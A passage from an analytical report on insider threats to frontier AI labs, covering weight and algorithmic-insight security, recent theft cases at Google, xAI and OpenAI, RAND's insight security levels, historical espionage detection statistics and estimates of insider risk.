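The size of the weights fully protects them from someone who has only an ordinary account and a notepad. A researcher who can only send questions to a model has no copy to remove, and Laatsch's method of copying by hand would be useless for a file that large. With a strict hardware cap on outgoing data, size should also stop someone who can read the weights from an office but can't raise the cap, approve a large transfer or enter the data centre. The cap is effective only if the model is very large and legitimate outgoing traffic is small.

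The large size of a weight file slows the people who run the network of a busy public service but doesn't stop them, because the service needs a fast outgoing connection. Size also does little against people who can approve exceptions to the limits on outgoing data, unless a second person checks each request carefully. Someone standing next to the server with a drive may be delayed by a quarter of an hour. The laboratory has to rely on sealed ports, searches, encryption and a colleague in the room to stop that person.

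Anthropic draws a similar line in its security planning. It aims to protect model weights from "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is outside the scope of its current protections. Because the label depends on access, it can include people with no special hacking skill.

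In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers, according to a security commentator's reading, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still listed limits on outgoing data and two-party approval among ten main controls for the weights, but it blacked out caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well these controls work.

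A government programme would have clearer authority to search its staff and ban their devices. But the government already had that authority when Regan and Martin worked with its classified material, and Regan still took out a gym bag full of documents and Martin an alleged 50 terabytes of data.

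## Insider cases at AI companies and secrets that need no large file

A cap on outgoing data protects only large files. Chip designs, source code and recorded conversations are small enough to pass under almost any cap that still lets people work. In three recent cases, insiders at AI companies took such material or allegedly tried to. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google. The claims against Xuechen Li, formerly of xAI, come from a civil lawsuit. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, but he has not yet stood trial.

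### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. They described Google's custom AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a large model. The seven categories of trade secrets listed in the indictment all concern this hardware and software, and none includes model weights.

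The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged the files came to more than 14,000 pages. At about 3,000 characters a page, that is roughly 42 megabytes of plain text, though diagrams would increase the size. A connection limited to 1 megabit a second would take 93 days to send a 1-terabyte model, but less than six minutes to send Ding's text.

Google had many of the controls that a government programme would use. It restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them, logged file transfers, compared badge scans with the locations of logins, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. The access restrictions didn't stop Ding because his job required him to see the material. From October 2022 to March 2023 he was in China, where he helped raise money for a start-up that had offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded a Chinese company of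 his own, and he told Google about neither company.

Google noticed him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. According to trial evidence in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

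Google searched his network history only after learning, around 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. The search found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Security footage showed a colleague scanning his badge at the office on three days when he was in China. Google's logs had contained evidence of the theft from the beginning, but the first person to ask questions accepted a plausible explanation, as had happened with Snowden's overfull drive.

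In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof and upheld the theft counts. He found that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

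On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The ruling described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), so a more careful thief might have stayed hidden for longer.

### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

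xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, sued Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses its former researcher of breaking a confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a California computer crime law and fraud. These are one side's claims in a civil case.

xAI alleges that in late July Li sold a second batch of his shares in the company, copied trade secrets to his own devices the same day, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs. The company says Li then confessed in two meetings and in a handwritten note. xAI later claimed that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, and that a second former employee had copied other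 code using Apple's wireless file sharing (Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*).

If these dates are right, xAI found the copying in a little over two weeks, far sooner than Google found Ding's. But by then the code was already on devices xAI didn't control.

xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it does not settle what Li did. xAI had presented questions about Li's past projects as an attempt to obtain its secrets. Lin considered them a routine part of hiring, and warned that otherwise employers could be liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets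 Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. An honest answer to such a question can still give away a useful technique, and the former employer may never find out.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the recorder was hidden with toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been installed about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

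The room had no security camera at the time. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to an employee. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) describes the other evidence in the criminal complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him going in and checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag left in another room and allegedly found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. Agents arrested him on 9 October.

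He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. According to Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, the charge carries up to five years in prison, and the material released by mid-October alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That was the company's own early assessment, made while the FBI was still investigating.

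Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' filing. Prosecutors made the allegation to show that he might flee, and a job offer from abroad does not prove that anyone asked him to record meetings.

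In November Alfozan's lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. A judge nevertheless allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). By 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke it, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

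### Why algorithmic insights are hard to lock up

Designs, code and conversations can all reveal algorithmic insights. A laboratory can't confine these insights to a few guarded servers, as it can with weights, because researchers have to know a technique to use it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines this problem, drawing partly on a workshop with 20 experts. The same training method may exist in code, a design document, messages between colleagues and the memories of the people who developed it. Protecting only one of these leaves the others exposed. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, while others fit into a few sentences.

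Some of the most valuable insights can be explained briefly. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is compact enough that workshop participants thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The list of ways to steal insights expands RAND's earlier list for weights from 38 entries to 44. The additions include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and getting it from former employees. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. They worried most about human sources, including honest staff who say too much at a conference.

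An insider may not need to copy anything to leak a secret. At least ten of the 83 offenders in PERSEREC's study had memorised what they passed on, and some of the atomic spies also relied on memory and handwritten notes. A search at the door can't find memorised information, and a laboratory can't tell from its logs whether an employee read a document to do their job or to repeat it later. If a rival starts using one of the laboratory's techniques, the laboratory may not be able to tell whether someone leaked it or the rival's own researchers discovered it.

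Ding could not have memorised 1,000 technical files, however, and someone who remembers only the main idea of a training method has to work out many of the details again. Controls on code and documents are therefore still useful, because they can leave a thief with a rough description of a system instead of the working system itself.

### RAND's levels for insights and what compartments cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the attackers in RAND's scale for weights. Each level includes the measures below it:

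| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, on top of ordinary company security |
| ISL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments; behavioural monitoring; no personal devices or removable media for AI research |
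| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Encryption between compartments; two people for access to the most sensitive insights; soundproofed rooms; limits on travel and remote work |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff; no access to more than one top compartment; no remote work; living quarters on site |

A laboratory could aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

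Compartments are the main defence at the higher levels because they limit how much any one person can give away, even from memory. But they prevent researchers from hearing about problems they could have solved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ISL5 rule against working in two top compartments particularly difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Oppenheimer objected to strict compartments at Los Alamos for much the same reason.

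RAND expects the restrictions to become noticeable at ISL3 and to change how an organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5. The workshop participants disagreed sharply about whether this would be worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict security would be a burden, so they disagreed mostly about how much a particular insight is worth. A laboratory can reduce the burden by compartmentalising only a few insights, but it has to recognise which ones matter before they spread.

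A programme that slowed its own research to protect its insights could lose some of the lead it was trying to keep. As an illustration, if strict compartments made a laboratory a quarter slower, 12 months' work would take 16 months. To make up for that delay, the compartments would have to prevent a rival from gaining at least four months for every 12 months' work the laboratory did. A delay of that size would make ISL5 hard to justify for any insight that rivals were likely to discover within a few months anyway.

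### What a thief gains from insights or weights alone

Someone who steals only the weights gets one working model, which falls behind as developers release better ones. The thief can train it further, and the weights also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

A thief who steals insights rather than model weights still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model, but can use a better training method for every later one. Ho and colleagues estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with insights a year ahead of its rivals' could match them with about a third of the computing power, and one two years ahead could do so with an eighth. A real theft would probably save less, because the thief would already know some of the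 techniques and might fail to make others work.

The report uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what better algorithms can achieve. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, and algorithmic innovations were at least part of the reason. But analysts have estimated that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware, and algorithmic insights are most useful to an organisation that can already train large models.

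A criminal group would therefore gain much more from weights than from insights, though it might sell an insight to someone else. A state with large data centres could gain more from insights over several years, especially if it was already close to the frontier. The two kinds of theft become harder to separate when a model can do AI research, because a thief with only the weights could use the model to develop new insights. This is the case Aschenbrenner worries about most.

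### What clearances would have changed

None of the three men would have been eligible for clearance under the ordinary rules, which require citizenship. Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan is a Saudi national. Li is a Chinese national with permanent residence in Canada, according to NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*. A classified programme would probably have excluded all three unless it made an exception to give them limited access.

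That would have resulted from the citizenship rule, without any investigator needing to spot something suspicious. The rule would also exclude many honest researchers. Three cases can't show that foreign staff are more likely to steal, particularly since companies and prosecutors may look harder at people with foreign ties. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all American citizens with Top Secret clearances.

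If Ding had been a citizen with the same history, a clearance investigation in 2019 would probably have found no sign of theft, because the first theft came three years later. Once cleared, he would have had to report foreign travel, and his five months in China would have prompted questions. But he hid his business activities from Google and could have hidden them from the government too.

A classified network would have made a bigger difference, because Ding could not have uploaded files from it to a personal account. He might still have taken out printed pages, as Teixeira did, but removing 14,000 of them would have required many trips. Classification would also have exposed him to laws that don't require prosecutors to prove he intended to help China. Teixeira received 15 years in prison for sharing secrets with online friends, while Ding received less than one year.

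Vetting would have found little in Li's case, at least on xAI's account. The share sales would have explained any sudden wealth, and taking a job with another American company is not a sign of foreign influence. A nondisclosure agreement would have added little, because Li had already signed a confidentiality agreement with xAI. A separate network would have prevented uploads to iCloud or GitHub, but Li would still have left with whatever he remembered.

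A background investigation might have helped most in Alfozan's case. If prosecutors are right about the messages, some date from the year OpenAI hired him. The clearance questionnaire asks about foreign contacts, so he would have had to disclose the relationship or commit a crime by concealing it. Security rules in a secure building would also have banned personal recording devices and kept people with no reason to be in the conference room out of it. These measures would not have stopped an executive who was entitled to attend the meetings and remembered what people said.

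## How convicted insider spies were detected

Google uncovered most of Ding's copying only after it heard that he had appeared at a conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Governments have also caught many of their spies through information from outside the workplace, such as a file bought from a Russian source or a phone call from a spy's former wife. These leads often took years to arrive, which would be far too late to stop a one-time theft of model weights.

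### How common each route was

In the PERSEREC study of 209 Americans, Herbig recorded every method of detection that public sources mentioned. The table gives shares of methods, since investigators often used several in one case:

| Known method of detection | Began 1947–1979 (66 methods) | Began 1980–1989 (85 methods) | Began 1990–2015 (107 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 32% | 28% | 36% |
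| Tip | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| Confession | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Offer for sale | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Telephone tap | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| Other | 23% | 12% | 17% |

Surveillance and tips make up roughly three-fifths of the known methods in each period. The "other" row includes suspicious polygraph results, financial analysis, police searches in unrelated cases and documents captured in the Iraq War. Routine security checks have no separate row, so they probably exposed few spies. Herbig cautions against reading much into the changes over time. Officials often withhold how they caught a spy, and the accounts they release may be vague or doctored to protect their sources.

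A newer study gives shares of people. Ruder (2025), in *Treasonous Tides*, reviewed 57 espionage cases that affected the US Navy and Marine Corps between 1898 and 2010:

| How the spy came to light | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Recruited foreign officers and other informants, customs searches of deserters, spontaneous confessions | One-third |
| Poor methods used by the foreign intelligence service | 20% |
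| Surveillance of foreign intelligence services | 20% |
| Reports from coworkers, partners, relatives or friends | Less than 20% |

The top row combines several detection routes, and about a third of these spies held no clearance, so the percentages describe cleared insiders only roughly. Ruder's main finding is that most of the leads came from outside the navy, through the FBI, the CIA, customs officers or allied governments. That finding is probably reliable because it doesn't depend on exact percentages. An AI laboratory's security office would probably also depend on outside leads.

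### Sources inside the foreign service

Even a spy who is careful at work and at home can be exposed by a foreign officer who changes sides. According to *Be Aware*, an undated security-training text reposted by Military.com, defectors, or agents and friends of the United States inside the foreign service, exposed about half of the American clearance holders who were arrested. The text cites no study for the figure, so it is hard to check. Ruder's equivalent figure for the navy is at most a third, but many naval spies were amateurs who never got as far as working for a foreign service, and half is believable for spies who did.

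Robert Hanssen's case shows how much can depend on one source. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Worst Cases of Espionage in US History* (2023) dates the FBI agent's spying to 1979–2001. The FBI knew someone was betraying its operations but spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. In 2000 it bought a file on the spy from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for $7 million. The Russians had apparently never learned their agent's name, but the file came with a recording of a telephone call and a plastic bag he had handled. FBI staff who expected to hear the CIA officer on the tape recognised Hanssen's voice instead, and the laboratory found his fingerprints on the bag. Agents watched him for several weeks and arrested him in February 2001, just after he left a package for the Russians in a Virginia park. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

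The FBI's own security system had not identified him. The purchase also required a Russian who had access to the file, had kept evidence from it and was willing to sell. No agency can count on finding such a person, let alone by a particular date.

Ronald Pelton left the National Security Agency in 1979 with money troubles and began selling what he knew to the Soviet Union in January 1980. According to GantNews, a KGB defector revealed his name, and he was arrested in November 1985. The FBI arrested Robert Lipka, another former employee of the agency, in 1996, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

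Intercepted messages can expose a spy in much the same way, as the Venona cables did with Fuchs, but usually only when the foreign service makes a mistake. Ruder describes a more recent mistake, in which a Chinese military intelligence officer gave the same contact details to two agents in the United States. The investigation of one led to the other, who had been getting classified information from Gregg Bergersen, a Defense Department official who pleaded guilty in 2008.

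### Watched embassies and false buyers

A volunteer spy has to find a buyer, and the obvious places to look are under surveillance. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) reports that at least 16 Americans since 1976 had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. In every case the FBI intercepted the approach, met the would-be spy, bought the material and made an arrest. Another volunteer threw a package of classified papers over the embassy wall with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which took the papers away.

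In a sting, undercover agents pose as the buyer. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, offered radar secrets for $25,000 to a man he believed was a KGB officer but who worked for the FBI. Cavanagh received a life sentence in 1985. Of the 83 offenders studied by Jaros and colleagues, 28 dealt at some point with an undercover agent or someone working for one. Stings did not necessarily uncover all 28, because investigators also use them to collect evidence against people they already suspect.

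Taylor and Snow used public information to study 139 Americans charged with spying during the Cold War or soon after it. Of the spies detected from 1945 to 1977, 23 percent were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38 percent of those detected from 1978 onwards. Both percentages leave out people who defected before they could be caught.

They give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court to approve wiretaps on foreign agents in secret. Before then, the government could tap telephones on a president's authority, but judges often rejected the evidence. Attorneys general approved an average of 177 such taps a year between 1965 and 1974, while the new court approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. Prosecutors could also use evidence from these court-approved taps in court.

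The law may well have helped, but the kind of person who tried to spy changed at the same time. Herbig found that many volunteers in the 1980s were young enlisted servicemen who wanted money and usually failed. In an earlier PERSEREC study of 117 spies, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, Wood and Wiskoff (1992) considered it equally likely that more inept people were trying to spy and that counterintelligence had improved. They also point to the Carter administration's 1977 decision to prosecute espionage more aggressively. The rise from 23 to 38 percent therefore doesn't measure how much better the FBI became at catching competent spies.

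In Ruder's naval cases, more than half of the spies were arrested before they had passed any information, and all of those were volunteers. Only about a fifth of the volunteers who wanted money succeeded in passing information, while every spy whom a foreign service had sent or recruited did so. This suggests that catching spies as they look for a buyer stops working when a foreign government approaches an AI researcher, because the researcher no longer has to make that risky search.

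### Wives, friends and colleagues

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling the Soviet Union the keys to enciphered naval messages in late 1967. He later brought in his brother, his son and a friend. He spied for more than 17 years, and for most of that time the Soviets could read much of the Navy's secret traffic. Ruder considers this one of only two strategically significant cases in more than a century of naval espionage, along with the Japanese spying that prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor.

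Walker's former wife, Barbara, had known about the spying for years. In November 1984 she called the FBI, but the office that took her report did not follow it up until a supervisor noticed it some months later. Agents then tapped Walker's telephone and in May 1985 followed him to a roadside in Maryland, where he left a bag of classified documents for the Soviets. They arrested him that night.

The Navy's checks did not detect Walker's spying. His former wife reported him long after their marriage had ended, and few security programmes would plan for such a report.

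In 1996, after a compulsory security briefing, Reg Brown, a counterintelligence analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported worries about his colleague Ana Montes, who was spying for Cuba. Scott Carmichael, one of the agency's investigators, interviewed her but found too little evidence to open a formal investigation. Camp (2019) recounts the case in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, drawing on Carmichael's memoir.

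Four years later Carmichael heard that the FBI was trying to identify an agent working for Cuba. By his own account, he matched the FBI's information to Montes within fifteen minutes. Neither Brown, who had named Montes without proof of spying, nor the FBI, which had evidence of a spy it couldn't identify, could have solved the case alone, and nobody connected their information for four years.

The FBI then needed permission for surveillance and enough evidence for a trial, without alerting Montes. She was about to move to a post at CIA headquarters with even more access. To stop her without singling her out, the director of her own agency suspended all such transfers, which drew much criticism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 she was due to see American military plans, so the FBI arrested her that month instead of collecting more evidence. She was later sentenced to 25 years in prison.

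Other colleagues have kept quiet about much clearer signs. Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant in West Germany, sold NATO war plans to Hungarian intelligence for more than $1 million. Camp reports that he showed off gold coins, hinted at illegal dealings and invited at least four colleagues to join a money-making scheme. None of them told anyone. One assumed that "Old Clyde had something going" on the black market, as many soldiers did. West German police arrested Conrad in 1988, about 13 years after he began spying.

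Jaros and colleagues found that 21 of their 83 offenders had talked about the thefts to someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler, usually a friend or colleague. People noticed worrying behaviour in 32 cases and reported it in 23 of them. The researchers don't say how many of these reports led to an arrest, and some may have had as little immediate effect as Brown's.

### Unexplained money and the search for Ames

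The CIA knew by 1986 it had a serious problem because the Soviets were arresting its sources one after another. According to Taylor and Snow, the FBI was looking for a spy inside the CIA as early as 1987, dropped the search in 1989 and resumed it in 1991. During those years Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests and paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of about $62,000.

A colleague who knew that Ames had not been rich reported his spending in 1989. The CIA investigated slowly, partly because Ames claimed that his wife's family in Colombia had money. Nobody established whether that was true. In 1992 investigators compared the dates of his bank deposits with those of his approved meetings with a Soviet official, and found that large deposits tended to follow the meetings.

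The FBI settled on Ames as its suspect in March 1993 and took almost a year to gather evidence that would hold up in court. Agents searched his rubbish and found a torn note about a meeting with the Russians. They arrested him in February 1994, the day before he was due to fly to Moscow on CIA business. He had spied for nearly nine years, and his spying had led to at least ten deaths.

The evidence of Ames's wealth had been available for most of that time. Many employees have money that a stranger couldn't explain, so the evidence proved little until someone compared it with his meetings. Taylor and Snow pass on a reviewer's suggestion that the CIA was looking for the wrong kind of person, because its staff had learned to expect a committed communist and Ames wanted money.

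Other spies gave themselves away more directly. Robert Haguewood, a sailor, told a stranger in a bar that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets, and the stranger was an off-duty policeman. Ariel Weinmann deserted from a submarine in 2005 with a laptop full of classified files and offered missile manuals to the Russian embassy in Vienna. Customs officers in Dallas stopped him the following March only because he was a deserter, and found classified documents in his luggage.

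Routine security checks played a small part in these cases, and sometimes nobody carried them out. Army rules required a reinvestigation every five years, but Conrad had none between his 1978 background check and his 1985 retirement. Ruder argues that such checks can even hinder detection. During the early Cold War, background investigations took up so much of naval counterintelligence's time that few people were left to look for spies, and Ruder links this to Walker's long career. Defenders of vetting can answer that continuous vetting is too new to have affected these studies. Automated checks might have flagged Ames's house much sooner, though someone would still have had to doubt his explanation.

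### Time from first offence to arrest

Herbig's figures show how long spies lasted:

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The fall in long careers, which Herbig calls heartening, comes partly from the study's end date. The list ends in 2015, so someone who began spying in 2008 and escaped detection for ten years could not appear in it, whereas someone who began in 1968 could.

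In the latest group, 48 people passed information, and 34 of them (about 71 percent) kept going for at least a year. The comparable figure for the earliest group was 77 percent. Counterintelligence either became much better at stopping first attempts or met more people who were easy to stop, but its record against spies who succeeded in passing information changed far less.

Jaros and colleagues could measure the time from first theft to arrest for 79 of their 83 offenders. Thirty-two were arrested within two years. The other 47 lasted longer, and 11 of them, including Montes, lasted more than ten years. *Be Aware* gives a more encouraging picture of cleared Americans arrested over a 20-year period. It reports that 26 percent were arrested before they did any damage and 47 percent in their first year of spying, but it does not explain whether the 47 percent includes the 26.

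### The spies missing from the data

All these studies leave out spies who have not been caught. Wood and Wiskoff say this of their own 117 cases. They add that some spies were caught but never prosecuted, and that nobody can tell from public sources how many. Decades after the war, the known number of spies at wartime Los Alamos rose from two to four.

The missing cases can distort the results badly. Suppose 100 people try to sell secrets. Forty call an embassy, and the FBI arrests them immediately. The other 60 are more careful, and investigators catch 20 of them years later. A study of convicted spies would include 60 people, two-thirds of them stopped at the first attempt. Of all 100 people, however, the FBI stopped 40 percent at the first attempt, and another 40 percent were never caught.

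Wood and Wiskoff found that people caught on their first attempt at espionage tended to be young, unmarried and junior in rank. Those who succeeded for a time were generally better educated, more often married and more likely to be civilians. Spies who were never caught presumably resemble the second group more closely, and so do most AI researchers.

Public studies of how spies were caught may overstate how often stings work and understate the role of foreign sources. A sting produces recordings that prosecutors can play in court, while a source in Moscow may stay secret for decades.

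The number of known spies depends on the definition. A newer dataset from the Cato Institute lists 1,485 people identified as having spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, while Herbig counts 67 who began between 1990 and 2015. The Cato figure includes commercial espionage against companies and individuals and is not limited to insiders, so it can't show how often cleared people steal. The Cato odds are that a person spied "and was identified", and none of these datasets can count spies who were never identified.

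### A single theft of weights

Most of these routes are more likely to expose a spy the longer the spying continues, because each meeting, payment and message is another chance for someone to notice. If investigators had a one-in-four chance each year of catching an active spy, they would catch about three-quarters of such spies within five years. At the same rate, an employee who needs one week to copy a model's weights would have about a half-percent chance of being caught before finishing. The real risk is not spread evenly over time, but the gap between these two figures is too large for that to matter much.

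Catching an insider after the theft would do less good with model weights than it did in the older cases. After Walker's arrest the Navy could change its keys and equipment, and the Soviets lost their access. Ruder therefore judges counterintelligence mainly by whether the Navy learned what the enemy had gained in time to adjust its plans, so a case can be a success even if secrets were lost. A laboratory would also want to know who had its model, but it couldn't change the weights in the thief's copy.

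The thief may also have no foreign contact. Of the 83 offenders in the study by Jaros and colleagues, seven had apparently never tried to pass their material to anyone, so no defector could have named them. A defector also couldn't name an employee who takes a model to start a company or sells it to a criminal group.

If a foreign government obtained the weights, it might find this harder to keep secret than having a file of reports. Running a large model takes a data centre and a staff of engineers, any of whom could become a source. The rival's models might also improve suspiciously fast. But the laboratory could infer from that only that something had gone wrong, not who was responsible. The CIA was in a similar position after losing its Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986, and it took until 1993 to identify a spy.

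Foreign sources would be far more useful before the theft. If an officer reported that his service was cultivating someone at a particular laboratory, the laboratory would have time to restrict that person's access. Stings could help after the thief had copied the weights but before handing them over, provided the thief was still looking for a buyer. Even then, agents who seized one drive would have to establish that there wasn't another.

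### The odds of capture and the length of sentences

A potential thief who expects to be caught and punished may decide not to steal. Nobody knows the true odds of capture, because nobody knows how many spies escape. Deterrence depends more on the thief's own estimate, which is often too low. *Be Aware* describes people who think they are cleverer than everyone else and have little fear of arrest. Some spies probably did not consider the odds at all. Taylor and Snow were amazed by the "abject stupidity" of many of the spies they studied, who took risks that a few minutes' thought would have ruled out.

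Sentences have become shorter on average. In Herbig's earliest group, 12 percent received less than five years in prison and 17 percent received life. In the latest group the figures were 42 percent and 6 percent, but the share who avoided prison altogether also fell, from 22 to 4 percent. Much of the change reflects the wider range of offences in the latest group, including leaks and breaches of export law. Courts can still impose long sentences on people who try to sell secrets to a foreign government. Bryan Martin, a Navy reservist who offered classified documents to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese buyer in 2010, received 34 years, although no documents reached China.

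The threat of prison is weakest against people who plan to leave the country. Eight of the spies in Herbig's two earlier groups defected before anyone could prosecute them, and Snowden was in Hong Kong before his employer started looking for him. A spy like Ames has to keep going to work for years and could be caught at any time, whereas someone who needs only one copy of a model can leave the same evening. An agent sent by a foreign government would also have a home country to return to.

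It would also do little to stop people who act on principle. Snowden gave his own name to the press. Herbig counted 24 offenders who took no money because they acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause. An employee who believed that a dangerous model should be public, or that no single country should control it, might accept a long prison sentence for leaking it.

Someone who wants money could be paid much more for model weights than any spy in the historical record was paid. Only four of the 209 spies Herbig studied made $1 million or more, and none of those who began after 1990 did. A model that cost nearly $200 million to train would be cheap to a rival government at $20 million. Prison sentences long enough to deter someone from selling a radar manual may not deter them from selling weights at that price.

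Prosecutors can also trade part of a long sentence for information. Since a Navy case in 1982, American prosecutors have offered spies a shorter term in return for a full confession, which the spy must back up by passing a polygraph examination. Ruder credits these bargains with producing a full account of the damage in every naval case after 1986. Martin would have received 48 years if he had not cooperated. After a theft of weights, such a bargain could reveal how many copies the thief had made, who had them and whether the encryption keys had also been taken.

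## Assembling and testing a programme for people with access to weights

A laboratory might learn who has its stolen model through a plea bargain with the thief, but it would not get the model back. An insider programme therefore has to stop thefts before a copy leaves the laboratory, and its designers first need to know how many insiders are likely to attempt one.

### How many insiders to expect

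About four million people hold American security clearances, and courts have convicted very few of them of stealing secrets. At least 53 of the 83 offenders in PERSEREC's study held a clearance when they started offending. That is fewer than two a year over about 32 years, or roughly one a year for every 2.4 million clearance holders. At that rate, someone who held a clearance for 25 years would have about a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming a convicted offender. This figure is rough because the number of clearance holders has changed over time and the study covers only one department.

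Let p be the chance that a person with access to the weights tries to steal them at some point. The person stays honest with probability 1 − p. If people make their decisions independently, all n of them stay honest with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one insider is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that any one person turns (p) | At least one insider among 50 people | At least one insider among 1,000 people |
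|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

The lowest value of p assumes that courts convict everyone who steals. If they convict only one offender in ten, the true rate is about 0.01 percent. Wartime Los Alamos had four known spies among roughly 6,000 staff, or about 0.07 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy is 3 percent among 50 people and 49 percent among 1,000.

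Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 reduces the risk by a factor of 13 to 20, depending on p. Nobody has shown that vetting can reduce it as much. The reduction holds only if the other 950 people cannot reach the weights another way, such as by borrowing a colleague's login.

The laboratory also has to count everyone who will have access over the model's useful life. If 50 people have access and a fifth of them are replaced each year, about 100 people will have had access after five years, which roughly doubles the risk.

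### Why a targeted team may be different

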